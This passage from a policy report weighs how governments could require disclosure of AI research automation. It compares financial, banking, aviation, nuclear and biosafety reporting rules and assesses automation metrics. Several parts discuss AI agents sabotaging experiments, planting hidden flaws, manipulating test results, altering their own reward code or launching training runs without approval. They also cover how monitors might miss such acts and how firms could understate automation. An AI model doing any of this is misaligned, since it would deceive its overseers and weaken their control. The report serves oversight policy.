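The SEC is meanwhile trying to loosen the schedule that ARI copied. On 5 May 2026 it proposed to let companies replace their three 10-Qs with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. The form would have the same content and deadlines as a 10-Q, and companies would choose their schedule once a year. The proposal was not yet final in late November. A&O Shearman expects final rules from the SEC's wider programme in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

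In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, Atkins (2026) argues that rigid rules have stopped companies and their investors from choosing the reporting frequency that suits them. He hopes a lighter burden will persuade more companies to list their shares and stay listed. Another SEC commissioner, Mark Uyeda, gives the example of a young biotechnology company with no revenue, whose investors learn more from progress on its one drug than from its quarterly finances.

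Investor groups disagree. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that the CFA Institute, the Investment Adviser Association and the CFP Board warn that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients. O'Melveny also doubts that companies would save as much as they hope, because longer gaps between regular reports might require them to file more 8-Ks and spend more on deciding what to include.

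Half-yearly filings would suit automated research badly, because the figures can change as quickly as Anthropic's did between March and August 2026. Suppose Anthropic had owed reports on a calendar-year schedule, with the SEC's longer deadline of 45 days:

> Quarterly: the July–September report, including August, is due by 14 November 2026
>
> Half-yearly: the January–June report is due by 14 August 2026, and August first appears in the annual report in 2027

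An official on the half-yearly schedule would not have seen the August figure of 26% until the following year, unless the rise had prompted an early filing. Atkins's argument for choice also depends on investors, who can demand more frequent figures and refuse to buy shares if they don't get them. A government office can rely only on the schedule set in its rule.

Uyeda's point about milestones also applies to research companies, where some events reveal more than any quarterly total, such as the first training run that agents launched without approval. Strauss and colleagues care more about which facts count as material than about how often companies report, and they want stronger event reports in exchange if quarterly reports disappear. For automation, ARI's combination of periodic and event reports still seems safest, because nobody yet knows which events will matter.

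### Customer checks and split transactions

Banks must find out who their customers are before opening accounts, a duty known as "know your customer". In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a version for companies that rent out computing power. A cloud provider would verify the identity of anyone renting enough chips to train a frontier model and alert the government to certain risks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required US cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still not final a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that part of it was based on.

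In both proposals, a business reports on its customers, as a bank does. This appeals to regulators because a provider has no reason to hide how many chips it rented out and can check the figure against its bills. But the reports would show little about an automated pipeline, because a provider knows who rented the chips and for how long, but usually not whether a person or an agent launched the jobs. Google owns its data centres, so it has no outside provider to report on it.

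The more useful lesson from banking is that people can evade fixed thresholds. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the rules under it have long required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 within 15 days. Banks must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, usually within 30 days of noticing them. Some people who know about the $10,000 threshold split their deposits to stay under it, for example by depositing $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday.

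A bank must add up a customer's cash transactions during one business day, so two deposits of $6,000 on the same day count as $12,000. It must also report a suspicious pattern, even if each deposit is small. Splitting transactions to avoid a report is a crime even if the money is legal, but a shopkeeper who deposits $8,000 each evening because that is what she earned has done nothing wrong.

A developer could split its computing in the same way. Suppose cloud providers must report any customer who uses more than 10^26 FLOP for one model. A company that needs 1.2 × 10^26 trains the model in three stages, each on a different provider's chips:

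> 3 × (4 × 10^25) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Each provider sees 40% of the threshold and reports nothing. Requiring the stages to be added up would help only if somebody could see all three, so the developer would have to report the total. A ban on deliberate splitting would also be useful, but hard to enforce. The company that ran 5,000 small experiments had an ordinary scientific reason for each of them, much like the shopkeeper with her daily takings.

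Adding up small changes would work well for ARI's early filings. Suppose the threshold is ten percentage points and Pellam's autonomous share rises by three points a month. If the regulator added up all the increases since Pellam's last early filing, regardless of any quarterly filings in between, the total would reach 12 points in the fourth month. Pellam would then owe an early filing, whether or not it had meant to avoid one.

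Banking also shows how easily a low threshold can overwhelm a regulator with reports. US financial institutions filed more than 20 million cash reports and about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year. Inflation is one reason, since the $10,000 threshold for cash reports stayed the same for half a century while the dollar lost most of its value. Lawmakers who set a fixed FLOP threshold can likewise expect it to cover more training runs as computing gets cheaper. But with so few frontier developers, an AI regulator would receive only a tiny fraction as many reports, so it can set its early-filing threshold low at first and raise it after seeing what arrives.

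### Cyber deadlines and aviation reports

New York's AI law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Department of Financial Services, which will house the new AI office, has enforced a similar rule since 2017. Its cybersecurity rule gives banks, insurers and other financial firms 72 hours to report certain incidents after determining that one has occurred. The two rules look related, but the shared deadline does not prove that legislators copied one from the other. A 2022 federal law on attacks against critical infrastructure also sets a 72-hour deadline, counted from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The FRONTIER Act uses the same formula.

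One of the department's cases shows the weakness of a reporting deadline when the company decides when the period begins. In 2019 an attacker got into the email account of an employee at Residential Mortgage Services, a lender, and the company never reported it. The department's examiners found evidence of the breach in 2020, and the lender paid $1.5 million the following year. New York's AI law improves on the older wording because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the reporting period. But someone would still have to look at the developer's records to discover that it had failed to report.

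Sean McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) introduced the public AI Incident Database. McGregor modeled it on aviation's collections of past failures, as a shared record from which others could learn. Airlines and manufacturers must report certain failures themselves, but his database relies largely on published accounts that volunteers submit, so it would rarely include failures inside a developer's own pipeline.

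US aviation rules define reportable events concretely. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident and of listed serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, engine debris that escapes other than through the exhaust, or the complete loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays. Manufacturers must report listed defects to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred.

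The rule about displays uses a percentage, as do many proposals for measuring automation. A pilot can count four blank screens out of six without defining a screen, but Pellam would first have to decide which chip-hours count as autonomous. Changing that definition moved its autonomous share for experiments from 5% to 45%.

NASA has also run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and others since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally does not punish an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would similarly stop governments from using a developer's report against it. The aviation system seems a better model for individual engineers, who often notice a problem before their company has decided whether it counts as an incident. A company could not meet its own duty to report by waiting for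 an employee to come forward.

Flying on US airlines became much safer as these systems developed, though better aircraft, training and air traffic control also contributed. The systems did not prevent a collision between a military helicopter and an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The NTSB then counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport had come within about one nautical mile of each other, with less than 400 feet of vertical separation. The data had existed before the crash, but nobody had acted on them in time. An office with three years of accurate figures on AI automation could fail in the same way if nobody had the job of deciding when to act on them.

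### Kilograms, pathogens and degrees of automation

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker studied how countries check each other's nuclear commitments and what a treaty on AI could borrow. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms. Inspectors compare a country's declared stock with what they measure and investigate any difference.

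The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long set even stricter terms for companies that hold such material. A licensee with as little as a gram must report a loss within one hour of discovering it. Reactor operators have had one, four or eight hours to report an event, depending on its seriousness, and 60 days to submit a full written account. An AI rule could also set deadlines by seriousness, allowing a few hours to report that an agent has altered its own reward code and several days to report a rise in the autonomous share of computing.

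Copying the quantity thresholds for nuclear material would be much harder. Two laboratories can weigh the same piece of plutonium and agree, and its weight is fairly directly related to what somebody could make from it. Chips and FLOP are the closest equivalents among the things an AI regulator might measure, which explains much of their appeal to treaty designers. The percentage of work that is automated is a less close equivalent because it does not measure how much harm the agents could do.

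Even good measurement failed when a country hid part of its nuclear programme. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA inspected the nuclear material it had declared. The agency later sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity. A company with an automated training pipeline could similarly report accurately on its main research cluster but leave another cluster or an internal model out of its filings.

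Biosafety rules have influenced AI companies' commitments more than they have influenced AI laws. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, loosely modelled its safety levels on the four biosafety levels, which tell laboratories how to contain dangerous organisms. Reporting deadlines for laboratories come from separate US rules on listed pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must notify the authorities immediately after discovering a theft, loss or release. The rules have also required a written form within seven days.

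The table compares how these rules start their clocks. ARI's filing is an advocacy proposal, and the rest are established US rules.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SEC cyber item | The company's finding that an incident is material | 4 business days |
| ARI's early filing | Discovery of a material shift in automation | 4 business days |
| New York's cyber rule for financial firms | The firm's finding that a reportable incident has occurred | 72 hours |
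| FAA rule on defects | The manufacturer's finding that a listed defect has occurred | 24 hours |
| NRC rule on lost nuclear material | Discovery of the loss | 1 hour |
| Rules on listed pathogens and toxins | Discovery of a theft, loss or release | Immediate notice, then a written form |

The shortest deadlines apply where discovering an event almost settles whether it is reportable, as when a technician finds an empty container. A company that finds its agents doing more of the research usually needs a committee to decide whether the change is material.

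Another part of biological oversight addresses a problem closer to that of automated research. Some experiments are dangerous because of what they might produce, and weight or volume can't measure that danger. A 2014 federal policy therefore listed seven effects, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment, and applied to work with 15 agents and toxins. Institutions with federal funding for life sciences had to review such work themselves and tell the funding agency the result within 30 days of the review. The policy depended heavily on the institutions' judgement and left out much privately funded research. The government also struggled to settle the policy's scope. It published a broader policy in 2024, and President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025.

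A list of effects still seems more promising for AI than trying to find a unit of automation comparable to the kilogram. A regulator could list specific changes in a pipeline, such as letting agents launch full-size training runs without approval, giving them write access to the code that rewards behaviour, or replacing human reviewers with a model. Companies make most of these changes deliberately, so the reporting period could start on the day of the decision. Pellam would then have had to report its new approval procedure by Friday 7 May, without calculating a share or deciding whether the change was material. The regulator would have to revise the list regularly, and would still need quarterly figures to find changes that nobody had thought to include.

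## Whether automation can be measured well enough to set a threshold

A regulator can list reportable changes in a pipeline without measuring how automated it is. But it needs a measure for a rule that applies once AI does half of a company's research, or one that requires an early filing after automation rises by ten percentage points. A good measure would rise when agents took over more of the work, and it would give two companies with identical pipelines the same figure. No measure has yet done both in practice. Some are already good enough for regular filings, where a mistake does little harm, but few could support a rule with heavier consequences.

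### Fourteen metrics

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics in March, six months before the paper on intelligence explosions that Alan Chan also led. They group the metrics by how a company would collect them. For anyone setting a threshold, it is more useful to group them by what they measure:

| What the metrics measure | Metrics |
|---|---|
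| What AI could do | Scores on tests of AI research; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks |
| How much AI does | Staff surveys; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; number and performance of researchers; distribution of computing; capital share; lists of what agents may do without approval |
| How fast AI improves | Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given test score |
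| Whether people keep control | Share of staged sabotage that monitors catch; tests for unwanted behaviour; defects in AI-made work; real attempts at subversion |

Several metrics could go in more than one row. A staff survey, for instance, can also show whether AI helps teams working on capabilities more than teams working on safety. Chan and colleagues worry about this difference because progress on safety is harder to measure and so may be harder to speed up.

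Tests of what AI could do give the earliest warning, since a model has to be able to do a job before a company can give it that job. But most existing tests cover software engineering, with a clear goal and nobody else to coordinate with. A rising score shows that automation is getting closer, but not how close it is. Measures of AI's share of the work reflect what a company actually does, but Chan and colleagues concede that by the time these measures show a worrying trend, there may be much less time to act.

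Measuring automation as a simple percentage also leaves out the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can check. It can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which few human employees would accept.

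### The four for governments

Chan and colleagues suggest reporting four of the metrics confidentially to governments. One is AI's part in high-stakes decisions. The people who approve a training run or divide chips among teams would answer a short survey about each decision. They would say whether AI had generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change, and how they had overseen the AI. A company could add these questions to its existing sign-off forms. But the answers would be subjective, and researchers may play down AI's contribution to protect their reputations.

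Governments would also receive the number and severity of subversion incidents, in which an AI system tries to sabotage an experiment, plant a hidden flaw in code or manipulate test results during real work. The count would include failed attempts, but it depends on how well a company looks for them. Suppose that agents at Pellam, the invented developer, make 100 attempts in one year and Pellam catches a fifth of them. It then improves its monitoring, and the next year it catches half of 60 attempts:

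> Year one: 100 × 0.2 = 20 reported incidents
>
> Year two: 60 × 0.5 = 30 reported incidents

Reported incidents rise by 50% while real incidents fall by 40%. A regulator could partly correct for this with another of the 14 metrics, the share of staged sabotage that the company's monitors catch. If the monitors caught 20% of staged sabotage in the first year, 20 reported incidents would suggest about 100 real ones. This correction works only if real attempts resemble the staged ones.

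The distribution of computing covers every large use of chips, including training, experiments, serving customers and "internal inference" (running models for the company's own staff and agents). If internal inference grows faster than the computing that serves customers, the company is probably automating more of its research and not just getting bigger. Rapid growth in customer use can hide this change. If Pellam doubles its internal inference from 10 million to 20 million chip-hours while customer use triples from 100 million to 300 million, internal inference falls from 10% of customer use to under 7%.

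Capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing:

> capital share = research computing costs ÷ total research spending × 100

The capital share should rise as agents replace people, and it is easy to calculate because companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes. But it can also rise when agents have not taken over any more work. Suppose Pellam spends $6 billion a year on research computing and $2 billion on everything else, for a capital share of 75%. If it spends another $4 billion on a bigger training run, the share rises to 83%.

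The two metrics from accounts and chip records are the easiest to collect but the least informative about danger. High-stakes decisions and subversion incidents are more informative, but companies would first have to define both. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments might receive industry-wide totals, which would protect trade secrets and still show a trend. However, a regulator could not use those totals to apply a threshold to any one company.

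At their workshop, Toner and colleagues produced a somewhat different list of indicators, which covers broad abilities such as carrying out long or messy tasks, scores on tests of AI research, and signs from inside companies. They arrange the research tests on a ladder that runs from engineering through experiments and new ideas to strategy. They knew of no tests for the top two rungs. Since full automation would require both, good data might become available only shortly before full automation. They suggest timing how long AI takes to climb the lower rungs as a partial substitute.

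They marked three indicators as both especially feasible and especially valuable: the length of task AI can complete, measurements of how fast training techniques improve, and researchers' impressions. They thought data on the size and sophistication of the tasks companies delegate would be valuable but harder to collect. They gave neither mark to the division of research spending, which is close to capital share. The two groups had different purposes, and a government may care more than a researcher about figures an accountant can verify. Still, the groups' different choices are a reason for Congress to leave the exact measures to a regulator that can revise them.

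### What the companies have published

Anthropic has published the most data on how much of its work is automated. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

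Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true gain was somewhat lower. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged whether the tasks succeeded.

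Anthropic's evidence on research judgement is less direct. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had its models propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, this doesn't show that the model's judgement is usually better. The result is more useful for comparing models, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51% in November 2025.

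Anthropic's automation index comes closest to what a regulator would want. In August, it put 26% of research work at AL4, where AI "leads", up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

OpenAI published its figures in September in *Research acceleration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own metrics, the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that these include tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

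eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Agents did little high-level planning. Experiments per active experimenter rose along with the use of OpenAI's coding agent and reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power by then, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI measures agents' work by how long they run, which may have little to do with how much useful research they produce.

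OpenAI and Anthropic even seem to define "success" differently. OpenAI's successes include tasks in which a person intervened, and its charts leave out uncertain outcomes. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. Suppose agents finish 80 of 100 tasks, but a person has to correct them during 45 of those 80. Anthropic's success rate would be 35%. OpenAI's would be 80%, or 89% if ten of the other 20 tasks ended uncertainly.

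### Half of AI research

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) suggests that decision-makers should revisit their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Language models drafted most of this RAND report under human direction. The threshold is clear and easy to remember, but whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on the measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports one such measure, the share of work in which AI at least "collaborates".

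| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Research work in which AI at least "collaborates" | Over 90% in August 2026 | Yes |
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Yes |
| Research work that AI "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | No |
| Research work with no human in the loop (AL5) | None in August 2026 | No |

These figures can all be accurate. Writing code is only part of research, and it is the part that agents do best. "Collaborates" includes much work that people direct closely. A company could report the figures at the top of the table to investors and those at the bottom to a regulator, and both reports would be true.

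Of the four measures, the share of work that AI leads seems the best basis for a threshold, because agents complete that work mostly by themselves. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve the work without understanding it.

### Five filings, two or one

Suppose a law required an early filing whenever a company's automation index had risen by a set number of points since its last early filing. Anthropic's index rose by about 25 points in the six months to August. If it had risen evenly, by about 4.2 points a month, these filings would have been due:

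> 5-point threshold: five filings, after 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6 months
>
> 10-point threshold: two filings, after 2.4 and 4.8 months
>
> 25-point threshold: one filing, after 6 months

With a five-point threshold, officials would hear from the company about every five weeks, which would make quarterly filings almost unnecessary. With a 25-point threshold, they would get no warning until the whole rise had happened. Ten points seems a reasonable starting point.

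The counts also assume that the company measures its index continuously. If it measures once a month, the five-point rule produces three filings instead of five. The index is up 8.3 points by the end of the second month, so the company files and starts counting again, then does the same after the fourth and sixth months. The other two counts stay the same. A law that set the number of points but not how often to measure would therefore let the company decide part of the threshold.

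Chance could produce a filing too. Suppose Pellam estimates its index each month from a random sample of 400 tasks, and the true share rises from 21% to 26%. The 95% margin of error on the difference is:

> 1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79 / 400 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 400) ≈ 0.059

The margin of error is 5.9 percentage points, so if Pellam measured a five-point rise, it could not be confident that the share had risen. A sample of 2,000 tasks would cut the margin to 2.6 points.

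A rise of ten points can also matter far more at a high level of automation than at a low one. If AI does its part of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, overall speed is 1 divided by the share left to people:

> From 20% to 30% automated: 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, then 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43
>
> From 85% to 95% automated: 1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7, then 1 / 0.05 = 20

Research gets 14% faster in the first case and three times as fast in the second. Real research is messier than this, but Chan and colleagues similarly argue that if people still do one essential task, such as setting the research direction, automating it could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics.

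A regulator could define a material change as a 25% relative drop in the share of work that people still lead. A company would file one disclosure when that share fell from 99% to 74%, as it roughly did at Anthropic, and another when it fell from 10% to 7.5%.

### Ratings and labels

Using models to rate the work is probably the only practical way to classify so much of it, but the index can then change just because the rating model did. If Pellam's old model rates 26% of tasks at AL4 and its new one rates 31% of the same tasks at that level, a five-point rule would require a filing even though the research had not changed. Pellam should run both models on the same stored tasks whenever it switches. People should also rate a sample without seeing the models' answers, because a rating model may share the blind spots of the agents whose work it rates.

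Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate their automation for fear of government intervention. Pellam could do so without making a false statement. Suppose agents lead 26 of its 100 research tasks. If Pellam splits each of the other 74 into three, agents lead 26 of 248, or about 10%, even though the same people and agents are doing the same work. Weighting tasks by the hours or computing they take would largely prevent this, as would requiring a company that changes its task list to recalculate its old figures.

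ARI's choice to measure shares of computing avoids arguments about what counts as a task, but a developer can mislabel computing too. If a person starts one large job and an agent launches 1,000 experiments inside it, Pellam could record all of that computing as human-launched. It could also run its agents through the service it sells to customers and count their computing as customer use. A regulator would need rules for both cases.

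Companies may also want to look more automated than they are, especially when they are raising money. Congress could require them to use the same definitions in regulatory filings and in statements to investors. A company that gave investors a high figure would then have to report the same figure to the government.

Even an honest company would struggle to define the total amount of work. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that the fraction of work done by AI is close to useless as a measure because AI changes what work a company does. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that greatly reduced one class of errors. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, and Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not otherwise have been done. They increased AI's share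 of the work without replacing anyone.

In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. A fixed list of tasks would omit this new work, so it might show automation close to 100% while a company was still hiring researchers.

### More automation, same pace

Automation doesn't always make AI improve faster, though that possibility is part of why governments care about it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. At such a company, the AI-written share of code could rise from 80% to 95% without new models arriving any sooner. Progress might speed up only when the company stopped having people review the code, and the AI-written share would not reflect that change.

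Faster measured progress can also be mistaken for a sign of automation. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code at the time, so AI-written code can hardly explain the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

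According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged during its time inside Anthropic that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working autonomously. It would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. So even an evaluator with unusually good access could not say with confidence whether a company was above or below a twofold threshold.

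Productivity figures are just as open to dispute. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would require a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that only about a fivefold increase in researchers' working speed would be needed. A true fourfold increase would therefore fall far short on Anthropic's estimate but be almost enough on Redwood's. Redwood also doubts that employees were four times more productive, though it thinks companies could measure the gain credibly with some effort.

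### Measuring what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues found no value in the metrics literature, for any of these metrics, above which the risk would be excessive. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its published automation figures would trigger limits. The difficulty may be hard to avoid. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom warned that a more concrete red line would be less relevant to the danger of an intelligence explosion.

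In October they published a proposal to test people's understanding. Auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to the training recipe, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people would explain what they did and why, without using AI to answer. Between them, they would need to understand the design, the software and the research process deeply, and know the results well. They would not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since the whole field struggles with that.

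The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company could not release any system that depended on the work, even for internal use, until its staff had filled the gap in their knowledge. The responsible unit could lose its authority to release anything after repeated failures.

A fairly small number of audits would reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of contributions would fail and auditors choose 17 at random, they will almost certainly find at least one failure. They could easily miss a rarer problem:

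> 25% would fail: 1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.99
>
> 5% would fail: 1 − 0.95^17 ≈ 0.58

A major advantage of this limit is its obvious purpose. If nobody at a company can explain a change, nobody there is in a position to approve it. But a team can fully understand a project that is still dangerous, and auditors would have to judge how much understanding is enough. No frontier company has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, which is little enough to make it worth testing whether the method works.

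The researchers also looked for signs of declining human attention in public code, using up to 162,000 accepted changes per quarter from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use in both early 2024 and mid-2026, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines on those changes fell to 46% of the early-2024 level. For changes with detectable AI use, comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 level.

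Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code by the end, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before on far more code. Some of the code may also have needed fewer comments. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive of reduced attention, which seems fair. Public projects may differ from the laboratories' private work, but the result still suggests that review rates can mislead. A company could truthfully report for two years that people reviewed 80% of its code changes while each review became much more superficial. A filing should therefore also include a measure of review depth, such as the median time a reviewer spends on each thousand lines.

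Until someone has tested a measure like this, it makes sense to use automation figures to trigger reports but not limits. If a noisy index triggers an unnecessary report, an official has to read an extra form, but a developer could lose months of work if the same error stops a training run.

### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can compare the test scores of released models, study public code, and estimate the number of researchers from sites such as LinkedIn. They can also use a company's spending to estimate roughly how it divides its computing. None of this shows how much a company uses agents to work on an unreleased model. Sarma and colleagues think that inferring automation from outside would be "far less reliable" than standardized monitoring by the companies.

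An auditor with access to company records could check much more. The auditor could check the capital share against the accounts, and the computing shares against the logs of jobs run on the company's chips. The auditor could also recount the share of merged code that AI wrote, but only if the company had labelled the code reliably. To check an automation index, the auditor could have another developer's model rate a sample of the same stored tasks. If one model rated 26% of the tasks AL4 and the other rated 45% AL4, the regulator would know not to rely on either figure.

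Staff surveys are much harder to verify, because nobody else knows how much time an engineer thinks she saved. Chan and colleagues suggest having outside organizations run the surveys with a standard method, which would at least stop a company from choosing convenient questions. A report of no subversion incidents is even harder to verify, because the company may have missed some that occurred.

Lists of what agents may do without approval are among the easier measures to check, and they also give some indication of danger. An auditor could compare Pellam's list with the settings on its systems and see whether an agent can start a full-size training run or change the code that rewards behaviour. The logs would show how often staff had granted exceptions and that a person had approved each remaining request, but not whether that person had read it.

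## Who receives the filings and who checks them

Automation figures are useful only if someone reads them and can verify them. IFP generally wants companies to publish what they know, but would not legally require them to publish automation figures. ARI would require quarterly filings and keep most of their contents confidential. The March 2026 paper that proposed 14 metrics suggests sharing four of them with governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

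### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

ARI would publish summaries only in the category of safety, evaluation and oversight, which it considers less commercially sensitive than the others and more useful to the public. Under this rule, the public might learn from the sample filing by Pellam, the invented developer, that people examined 10% of the autonomous outputs in safety work. But it would not learn that they examined only 1% of the training data unless the regulator treated every review rate as a matter of oversight.

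A full filing could help a competitor. If Pellam's models were improving unusually fast, a rival would like to know that agents did 70% of the computing for training data. IFP expects companies' internal models and research advances to become more valuable to foreign intelligence services, rival companies and even AI agents as automation advances. An office that held complete filings from six laboratories would also be an attractive target for theft, so confidentiality depends on the office's security. ARI asks for security controls that match the sensitivity of the filings, and for exemptions from freedom-of-information requests to protect trade secrets.

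IFP considers the problem manageable. It argues that most leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the general science, such as how abilities improve with more computing power, so publishing it would change little. For figures about one company's automation, IFP argues that the public interest is strong enough to justify publication. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about, and accepts that only the government should see some especially sensitive information.

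The reply about general science is convincing, but it does not cover Pellam's 70%. A better defence of publishing that figure is that it shows how much agents do but very little about how they do it. To copy Pellam's pipeline, a rival would need the agents' tools and instructions, which Pellam would not have to disclose under either ARI's quarterly figures or IFP's list of automation metrics.

Publication would also let outside experts use the figures to model where automation is heading, and others could correct their mistakes. A regulator's own analysts might do this well, but there would be few of them, and nobody outside could check their work if the filings were confidential.

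After the Hugging Face attack, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued against keeping AI rules secret. It compared AI with banking, where outside auditors need to understand how the rules define a violation and customers need to know that their bank meets strong standards. This is compatible with confidential filings, since ARI would publish the rules and every company's safety framework. But the argument about accountability also applies to the filings, because the public can't judge whether the regulator is enforcing the rules without knowing what companies told the regulator.

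Industry totals look like a compromise, but with so few companies they hide a lot. Suppose there are six developers of equal size. AI does 20% of the research at five of them and 80% at the sixth, which then rises to 95%:

> Before: (5 × 20% + 80%) ÷ 6 = 30%
>
> After: (5 × 20% + 95%) ÷ 6 = 32.5%

The published total rises by 2.5 points while one company hands almost all its research to agents. The totals would also reveal a little about individual companies' rivals, because a company can subtract its own figure and work out the average for the others. A regulator could publish the highest and lowest figures alongside the total without naming the companies, although people in the industry might guess which one had the highest.

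### The two Federal Trade Commission bills

Two bills in Congress would require disclosure under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive business practices. Neither appears to cover automated research.

Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs announced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, on 26 March 2026. The FTC would set disclosure rules for the largest models after consulting other agencies. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* lists the main disclosures as summaries of training data and how the company governs it, the computing power used for training, the model's purposes, and precautions on sensitive subjects such as elections and weapons. The sponsors' press release, carried by Capitol Releases, adds "model training mechanisms", the phrase most likely to cover an automated training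 pipeline. But a company could describe its mechanism as reinforcement learning on mathematics problems without mentioning that agents chose the problems.

The bill also aims to have companies document their data and testing before commercial deployment, so a research model that never went on sale would probably not be covered. It exempts "fully open-source" models, so a laboratory that published its models would have no obligations for them, however few people worked on them.

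Beyer does not want companies to give away their "secret sauce". In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, suggests that companies might distrust the agency's rulemaking while it faces accusations of politicization. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, thinks the bill would mostly create new grounds for suing AI companies. His worry makes most sense for disclosures about training data, since several developers already face copyright claims. A figure for human review would be of very little use to a copyright owner.

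*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democrats and two Republicans planned to introduce the Senate measure, the AI Systems Transparency Act, on 24 September. Companies would disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and how they prevent misuse or dangerous operation, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*. The act would cover both open and closed models. Companies would have to update their disclosures when they released a new model or substantially changed an existing one. Pellam's decision to let a second model approve code changes would probably not have required an update, because it changed how Pellam worked but did not change any model that day.

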